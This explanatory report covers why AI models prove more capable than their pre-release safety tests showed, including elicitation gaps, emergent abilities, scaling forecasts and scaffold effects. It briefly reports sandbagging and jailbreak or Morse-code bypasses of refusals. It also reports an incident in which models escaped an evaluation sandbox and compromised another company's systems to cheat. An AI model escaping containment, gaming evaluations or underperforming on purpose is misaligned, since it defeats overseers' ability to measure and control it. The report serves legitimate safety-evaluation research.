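# Why AI models turn out more capable than their safety tests showed: missed abilities and abilities that appear with scale

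## How can a tested model turn out to be more capable than its tests showed?

A capability surprise is an ability of an AI model that becomes known only after the tests used to decide on its release. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most advanced models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, chiefly in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. They use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Sometimes the results show less than the model can do. This can happen because the testers failed to draw out an ability the model already had, or because a larger training run produced an ability that smaller models gave no reason to expect.

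### From training run to working system

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights mainly in pretraining, when the network predicts each next word or word fragment in an immense quantity of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The average error, known as the pretraining loss, falls smoothly as training runs grow. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a pretraining run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

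Post-training then adjusts the same weights, usually with much less computation. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This has brought large gains on hard problems, but it requires more computation every time someone uses the model.

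A model's performance can change a good deal after training, even if its weights stay fixed. It depends on the wording of the prompt and on the tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a command line. A scaffold is a program around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools, keep notes and check its work, which turns the model into an agent that can pursue a long task. The token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt, limits how far it gets. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them again.

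*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls all these techniques post-training enhancements. It estimates that the fine-tuning some of them require typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost. Many people besides the developer can therefore improve a model after its release. Testers use the same techniques for elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also lists setups in which several copies of a model debate and criticise one another's answers.

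### How a test score feeds a release decision

Testing starts from a threat model, which is specialists' account of how an attack would unfold and which steps would stop most people. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a description of current practice by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, sorts tests by how much effort they take. The least demanding kind takes days and compares the new model with an older one already judged safe, mostly on standard question sets. A bottleneck test measures a skill that attackers usually lack, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and compares the model's score with that of human experts. The most demanding kind simulates a large part of the attack with harmless substitutes, giving the model to some novices but not others.

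Cheaper written tests and more expensive laboratory trials can give different results, so a high score on a written task doesn't show that someone could make a weapon. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

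Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and tests count a refusal as a failure. But attackers may be able to get round refusals with a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") or a little fine-tuning, so testers often use a version of the model that refuses less.

Hacking tests show how scores can inform decisions about developing and releasing a model. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a prepared computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber ability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at that level until it has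 sufficiently reduced the risks. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reads separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends to the leadership whether to deploy it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level.

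The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar rule, which allowed deployment if a model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the stronger safeguards were already in place. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Davidson and colleagues cite the company's 2023 scoring rules, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Under any such rule, a model that scores too low is released with weaker protections than it needs.

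### Why the score is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but one that fails may have failed for reasons other than lack of ability. The prompt may have been poor, a necessary tool may have been missing, the budget may have run out, or the model may have refused. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. This is why Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

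One example comes from a set of tests called CyberSecEval 2. In the original run, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error in software. Project Naptime then ran the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers obtained and the score the same model reaches with better elicitation. If S(M, E) is the score of model M under elicitation method E, the gap is S(M, E₂) − S(M, E₁), where E₁ is the testers' method and E₂ is the better one. For GPT-4 Turbo, with a single attempt in the new scaffold, the gap was 71 − 5 = 66 percentage points. Nobody can compute the largest possible gap, because that would require trying every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

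A score therefore means little without the conditions that produced it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration. In their audit of the academic literature, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the test is sound. A model can succeed from memory if the questions and answers were in its training data, and multiple-choice formats sometimes allow shortcuts. Bengio and colleagues also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that models often do better in tests than in practical work. The elicitation gap is the opposite error, and one test can have both, overstating how useful a model is in an office while understating what a determined hacker could get out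 of it.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse, testers do not need to find everything a model could ever do, only what attackers could find. That standard is more manageable, but someone has to show that the testing meets it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this criterion because the developer's framework named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but did not show that the effort matched what likely attackers would invest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds more broadly that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

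### Two sources of surprise

The GPT-4 Turbo case belongs to the first source, the missed ability. In a hypothetical example of the same problem, a developer asks its model to find the security flaw in each of a hundred programs by reading the code and replying once. The model finds four, and the company releases it. Three months later, a customer connects the same model, with its weights unchanged, to a debugger and lets it work on each program for an hour. It finds sixty.

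The second source is emergence, where an ability is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Suppose a developer tests a small and a medium-sized model on deciphering coded messages, and both score zero. The developer then trains a model ten times larger, assumes from the trend that it will fail too, and releases it after a short check of general skills. Users soon discover that the large model can decipher most messages when simply asked. Researchers disagree about how often abilities appear this abruptly.

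This developer was surprised because it relied on results from smaller models instead of fully testing the new one. A full test of the large model, using the old prompt, would have found the ability before release, so emergence alone would not have caused the surprise.

Real cases are seldom this clear-cut, because both the model and the methods have usually changed by the time an ability is discovered. To sort these cases, this report proposes two questions that do not come from the literature. Would the tested weights have shown the ability under the later method? Would the new model have shown it under the old method? In the notation above, the answers depend on S(old model, later method) and S(new model, old method), two combinations that people rarely run.

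| Tested weights, later method | New model, old method | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ability appears | No ability | The method: testers had missed the ability |
| No ability | Ability appears | The training: the ability is new |
| Ability appears | Ability appears | Either change was enough; the old model had the ability, and the new one shows it more readily |
| No ability | No ability | Both changes together |

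If there is no new model, as with GPT-4 Turbo, only the first question applies. An answer in the table's second row means that the ability is in the new weights, but it doesn't prove emergence. A new generation usually differs from the last in its data and post-training as well as its size, and the older models' scores may have been rising steadily enough to predict the ability. The rule also works only if someone can still run the old weights, and it gives no clear answer in some cases, such as when fine-tuning was so heavy that it may have taught the model the ability.

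### Known methods and later inventions

Testers can miss an ability because they didn't use an existing elicitation method, or because the method that would have revealed it hadn't been invented yet. Only the first is a lapse on their part. To address both cases, Davidson and colleagues say testers should use the best enhancements available at the time but still treat the result as a lower bound, because future enhancements may raise it. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later, so developers may leave a margin for better techniques or treat a result as valid for a limited period.

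Some cases are hard to place on either side. Project Naptime's scaffold was new, so the original testers of GPT-4 Turbo could not have used it, but Davidson and colleagues had already catalogued its general ingredients (scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts) in 2023. The testers could probably have foreseen a substantial gap, though not its size. Cases are also hard to place when a method is well known but takes more time or computing power than a team has before launch.

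### What a capability surprise is not

People often use the term for a safeguard that someone has bypassed. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users wrote to it in Morse code, a problem discovered only after its release. This was mainly a failure to refuse, since the system could already produce the instructions and its safeguards did not cover requests in Morse code. A company can measure a dangerous ability correctly and still fail to block its use. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore separates tests of raw capability, done before any safeguards are added, from tests of whether the safeguards hold.

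Unexpected behaviour is a separate issue from missed abilities. Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, what it tends to do. CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for example when it obediently helps a criminal, and misaligned without being dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The escape showed both an unexpected propensity to leave the environment and the capability to do so by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

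An ability that nobody thought to test is harder to distinguish from one that the tests failed to elicit, because both are discovered late. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, trained partly on genomic data, that spots biological threats human experts have missed. Because the testers never tested for this ability, there is no low score to explain and no elicitation gap to measure, and a better scaffold for the existing tests would not have helped. The fault is in the threat model that the testers used to decide what to test.

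## Do new abilities appear suddenly as training runs grow?

Many published charts show abilities appearing suddenly, with small models failing a task almost completely and a larger model succeeding. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how much of this jump comes from the models and how much from the way people score them. The answer matters because a developer who could forecast an ability before a training run would know to test for it afterwards.

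### The original claim

When developers increase the number of weights (also called parameters), the training text and the computation together, the pretraining loss falls along a power law, with each tenfold increase in scale cutting it by roughly the same proportion. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that individual abilities can improve much less steadily. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Those with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

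Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather, which is harder for one day than for a whole season. The loss is an average over an enormous range of text, so a model can go from failing any one task to mastering it with hardly any effect on the loss. They also noted that because people can ask a model anything, an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to give the right input.

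In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases, which they called emergent abilities, and concluded that nobody could have predicted them simply by extrapolating from smaller models. One case is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and one worked example in the prompt, did no better than chance. Its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and suggested trying a different kind of model. But more scale was enough for Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design and scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training computation.

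### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose the answer to a problem takes ten tokens (the words, parts of words or digits that a model writes one at a time), and the grader accepts it only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The researchers acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation gives curves much like the published ones.

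| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model can improve steadily while its exact-match score rises sharply. Suppose its accuracy on each token of a ten-token answer goes from 80% to 90% to 95%. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so each step roughly halves the loss. Under a power law, the loss halves each time scale grows by some fixed factor. Over the two steps, the exact-match score climbs from 11% to 60%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5.

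Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half its tokens right would answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test and appear to lack the ability. Charts also mislead when developers have trained only a few large models. If an ability grows gradually over a tenfold increase in computation and nobody trains a model in between, the chart shows a sudden jump.

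Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting the edits needed to correct each one, instead of requiring an exact match, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match. They also found that over 92% of the cases other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, were scored either by exact match or by a multiple-choice rule that gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first. By choosing a harsh enough score, they could also make abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence.

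Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the models were already giving the correct answer a higher probability at sizes where their scores stayed near chance. But this did not let anyone predict the size at which the scores would start to rise.

### When only complete success counts

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the arithmetic but didn't think it made all emergence a mirage. In his 2023 post *Emergent abilities and grokking* on the blog Windows on Theory, he imagined an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The jumps get gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty over a short stretch. A coach could plot the height instead and get a smooth curve, but success would still depend on clearing the hurdle.

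Many practical tasks are like this, especially those that require a long chain of reasoning. An intrusion into a computer system, for example, may gain the attacker nothing if it fails at the ninth of ten steps. If a model completes each step with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, the table above applies to steps as well as tokens. If p rises from 80% to 95%, the model goes from rarely finishing a ten-step attack to finishing it more often than not.

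Testers can get some warning of new abilities by counting the steps a model completes as well as the tasks it finishes. But Barak argues that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, particularly before anyone has solved it. A developer might therefore predict the next model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

### Jumps that remain under gentler scores

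Changing how a test is scored does not always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted test scores against pretraining loss because model size alone is a poor guide to ability. For example, Meta's LLaMA-13B had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training computation.

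Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The four were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The 2.2 figure can't be applied to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

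Compounding could explain why scores rise late on the word problems, which require an exact final answer, but it can't so easily explain the late rise on MMLU and C-Eval, where the model only picks an option. Du and colleagues rescored both tests by the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any small amount, and found that the scores still stayed flat and then climbed.

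They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to show that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under a continuous score. In the new experiments the score improved before the threshold, but the improvement was misleading. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, which is better than the score of a model that puts most of its probability on one option and is usually wrong. Models can therefore improve their Brier score just by spreading their probabilities more evenly, and before the threshold none scored below 0.75. Some of the smoothness in the LaMDA curves could have the same cause.

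*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found that the jump persisted under a probability-based score on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

Part of the jump on MMLU may come from the format of the questions. The usual version lists four options and asks for a letter. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, instead checked which written-out answer the model assigned the highest probability. Scores on this version improve across a wide range of model sizes, whereas models can't handle the letter version until they have several billion parameters. Some small models therefore probably had knowledge that didn't show up in their letter answers, so this part of the jump looks more like a missed ability than a new one. But format can't be the whole explanation,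 because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved smoothly in the experiments of Du and colleagues. They suspect that MMLU scores rise late because its questions are harder.

### A steep rise and an unpredictable one

The original claim was that new abilities appear both abruptly and unpredictably, but an abrupt change can be predictable. Water, for example, boils abruptly at a known temperature. Similarly, someone who knows the trend in per-token accuracy can calculate the steep exact-match curve before training the larger model.

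Scores can also be hard to predict even when they don't jump. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and sorted them by how scores changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). The other 28 included tests where scores jumped suddenly, fell as models grew, went up and down, or showed no trend. Small changes in the experiment could change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one research group's models and an irregular one in another's, perhaps partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer options.

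Continuous scores make improvement look less sudden, but they do less to make it predictable. Schaeffer, who led the "mirage" paper, returned to the question a year later. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to changes in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 5% to 30%. It is more likely to produce the right answer than before, but it now gets the question wrong because the wrong answer is more probable. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how the probability of every option will change.

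On a science test called ARC Challenge, training computation correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the raw log-probability of the right answer for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the listed options, the share of questions with a strong correlation fell to 40%. Marking answers as right or wrong lowered the share further, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

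Luck in training also adds uncertainty. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add the longer numbers and those that had not, and the clusters remained even with a continuous score. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. A chart with one run per size could therefore show either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

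The same group then partly reset the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached 25% or more. A version three times larger learned the format every time. Repeating this with a frontier model would be too expensive, so the evidence comes from small models. If large models behave similarly, a developer who trains only one can't tell from its size alone which of the two groups it will fall into.

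How steep a jump looks depends a good deal on how the ability is scored. The claim that some abilities are hard to predict has held up better. Predictability matters more than steepness for a release decision, because a steep rise won't surprise a developer who has forecast it, while even a gradual rise can if nobody expected it and a year passes between models.

### How well can developers forecast abilities?

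Snell and colleagues write that once some existing models score above chance on a task, developers can often predict quite accurately how well later models will do on it. If every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend, although fine-tuning small models on the task sometimes shows in advance that later models will gain the ability.

Most of the good results concern the first situation. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the test scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion. They first estimated how the loss on correct answers would fall as models and training data grew, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a test score. Training the small models took about 1% of the computation used for the two large ones. The predictions were within 2 percentage points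 on four of the eight tests, and the average error across all eight was about 4 points. The group left out two other tests because their results were too noisy.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted test scores directly from training computation. After adjusting scores for guessing, they fitted −ln Q = A / C^α, where Q is the share of questions answered correctly, C is the training computation, and A and α are constants for each test. For models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than those used for the fit, the average error was 2 points across 12 tests, and the error on GSM8K was 5.6 points. They fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the method needs models that already show some of the ability.

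The two groups disagree about whether to predict scores in one step or two. Krajewski and colleagues found one step more accurate, while Bhagia and colleagues missed by more than 30 points when they tried it. They used different formulas and training setups, which fits Lourie, Hu and Cho's warning that a trend found in one setup may not hold in another.

Newer methods are designed to detect progress that test scores don't show. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a worked solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and measure how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps well when given a solution to read. The group used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented model, to predict its scores at step 1.4 million, about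 18 times as far into training. The average error across ten tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from the loss on ordinary web text and 5.5 for predictions from the amount of computation. But these were fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and all the results came from one training run. For harder reasoning tests, the group showed that it could extrapolate the new measure during pretraining, but not the test scores.

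Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead looked inside 30 small language models trained with identical settings. The study tracked induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A simpler component, which lets the model look back at the previous token, formed first. When it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977), typically 975 training steps in advance, or about 15% of the run. The method works before a model has the ability, but only if researchers already know which component to look for. Howe limits the claim to small models and abilities with known precursors.

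Small experiments can also forecast the loss of larger models, if they are done carefully. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted power laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on one with 268 million. When they tried just 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not see a power law. They needed 256 combinations to fit one accurately, and small errors still grew when they extended the curve to larger models. They assume, from earlier research, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, but even a correct forecast of the loss would not tell a developer what those abilities are.

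None of these studies tried to predict results on the kinds of test that matter most for release decisions, such as hacking campaigns or laboratory work. They mainly used exam questions, mathematical problems and short programs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that power laws which hold in controlled experiments often fail in realistic settings, and that models with similar amounts of training computation can perform very differently after post-training, which often draws out abilities they already had. A forecast based on pretraining alone leaves out those gains.

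## How much do prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning add to a finished model?

Improvements made after pretraining are hard to compare. If a better prompt raises a mathematics score by 10 points and a web browser raises a general knowledge score by 10 points, the scores alone don't show which improvement is bigger. Davidson and colleagues proposed converting both into training computation, or compute. Larger training runs raise scores on most tests, so each improvement can be measured by how much larger a run would have to be to match it.

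### Converting an improvement into training compute

The answer is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
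3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

In one example, a model wrote many solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier, which is a model trained to judge whether a solution is correct, chose which one to submit. Scores were about 8 points higher when the verifier had learned from human marks on every step of a solution than when it had learned only from whether the final answer was right. With verifiers trained only on final answers, a model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher (72% instead of 52%). If scores rise by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the training compute.

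Published results often give only a lower bound on the gain from these methods. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

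### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five kinds and estimated their gains and costs from other researchers' results. They estimated that most of the enhancements improved performance as much as training with more than 5 times the compute would have, and some as much as training with more than 20 times the compute.

| Kind of enhancement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
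|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for a chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolds | An agent that searches through possible programs | More than 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
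| Better data for fine-tuning | Carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text | About 5 on easier tests, more than 67 on the hardest | 10% | Unchanged |

The one-time cost of these methods was usually small. Some also made each use far more expensive, but someone who needs only one answer may be able to afford even 200 times the normal price.

These figures are rough, and they describe models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen tests that favored their techniques. Many of the gains were also narrow. Toolformer, for example, had access to a translation system but showed no significant improvement at translation.

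The measure can also mislead. The estimate for chain of thought relied on the largest PaLM model, which was trained on too little text for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher, which would have made the estimated gain smaller. The ratio also becomes enormous when extra training barely helps. For one mathematics test, a simple trend line put the combined gain from cleaned data and majority voting at a factor of 1.2 million, and the group considered such figures implausible. On tasks that require browsing the web or running code, the ratio is meaningless because a model without those tools can't succeed at any size.

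Multiplying the gains from several enhancements can overstate their combined effect, because a second technique often fixes some of the same mistakes as the first. The gain from a single technique can also change with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study of pretraining methods, expresses it as a function of training compute instead of one number.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later applied the measure to OpenAI's o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute to match o1. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without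 extended reasoning. Assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, it attributed roughly half the gain to the new training and half to the longer reasoning.

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and developers now train models to do it. Testers of a current model therefore start with much of the gain from chain of thought, and a release decision should depend on how much more capability other people can add.

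### What outsiders could add to GPT-4

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure how much prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning add to a finished model. It put together 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small website, breaking into a practice computer and answering research questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had stopped rising.

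METR first tested GPT-4 before any post-training, in a simple scaffold that could run only commands and Python programs. It solved 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% in the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model also proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. This version solved 38%, but the increase from 30% to 38% was not statistically significant.

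OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 improved METR's best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically more capable.

The experiment may have exaggerated the developer's share. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% was probably too low. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, while someone with the weights could have done more. The tasks also resembled ordinary work, which OpenAI had presumably trained the model to do. Dangerous tasks may be further from that training and leave more room for improvement.

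A test of an early checkpoint can therefore show much less capability than the finished model will have. After good agent training, a new scaffold should add less, but later post-training by the developer can still add a lot.

Two years later, METR checked whether its plain scaffolds were causing it to underestimate newer models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It used each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's scaffold as in Claude Code. GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's scaffold, and may have done slightly worse.

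The commercial agents were at some disadvantage because people usually supervise them, whereas in METR's tests they worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR thought small changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve the results.

### When the scaffold makes a large difference

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled experiment on a different kind of task, found much larger differences. Its 139 questions require searching the web, reading files and combining the findings. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds. In the first, called ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete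 plan before it can use any tools.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct scaffold and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault in Anthropic's service, and the gap falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus depended on the scaffold about as much as Haiku did.

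The experiment doesn't show that planning caused the improvement. The ReAct scaffold had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. Those two shared their tools and gave Opus a similar advantage over ReAct, so much of the gap may come from the tools. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, and a written plan may have partly made up for the missing reasoning.

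Results on software tasks vary just as widely. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests changes to real software, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard scaffold. On another coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one.

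In a larger controlled test, however, the choice of scaffold made little difference to success overall. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds, one of which offered only a command line. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success, differences between models for 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds for 0.3%. Two of the models scored nearly the same in all three scaffolds, while the third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one of them. The scaffold sometimes had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

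The gap between scaffolds on software tasks also seems to have narrowed as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, lists published scores of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The last range covers only three scaffolds, though, and combines two models.

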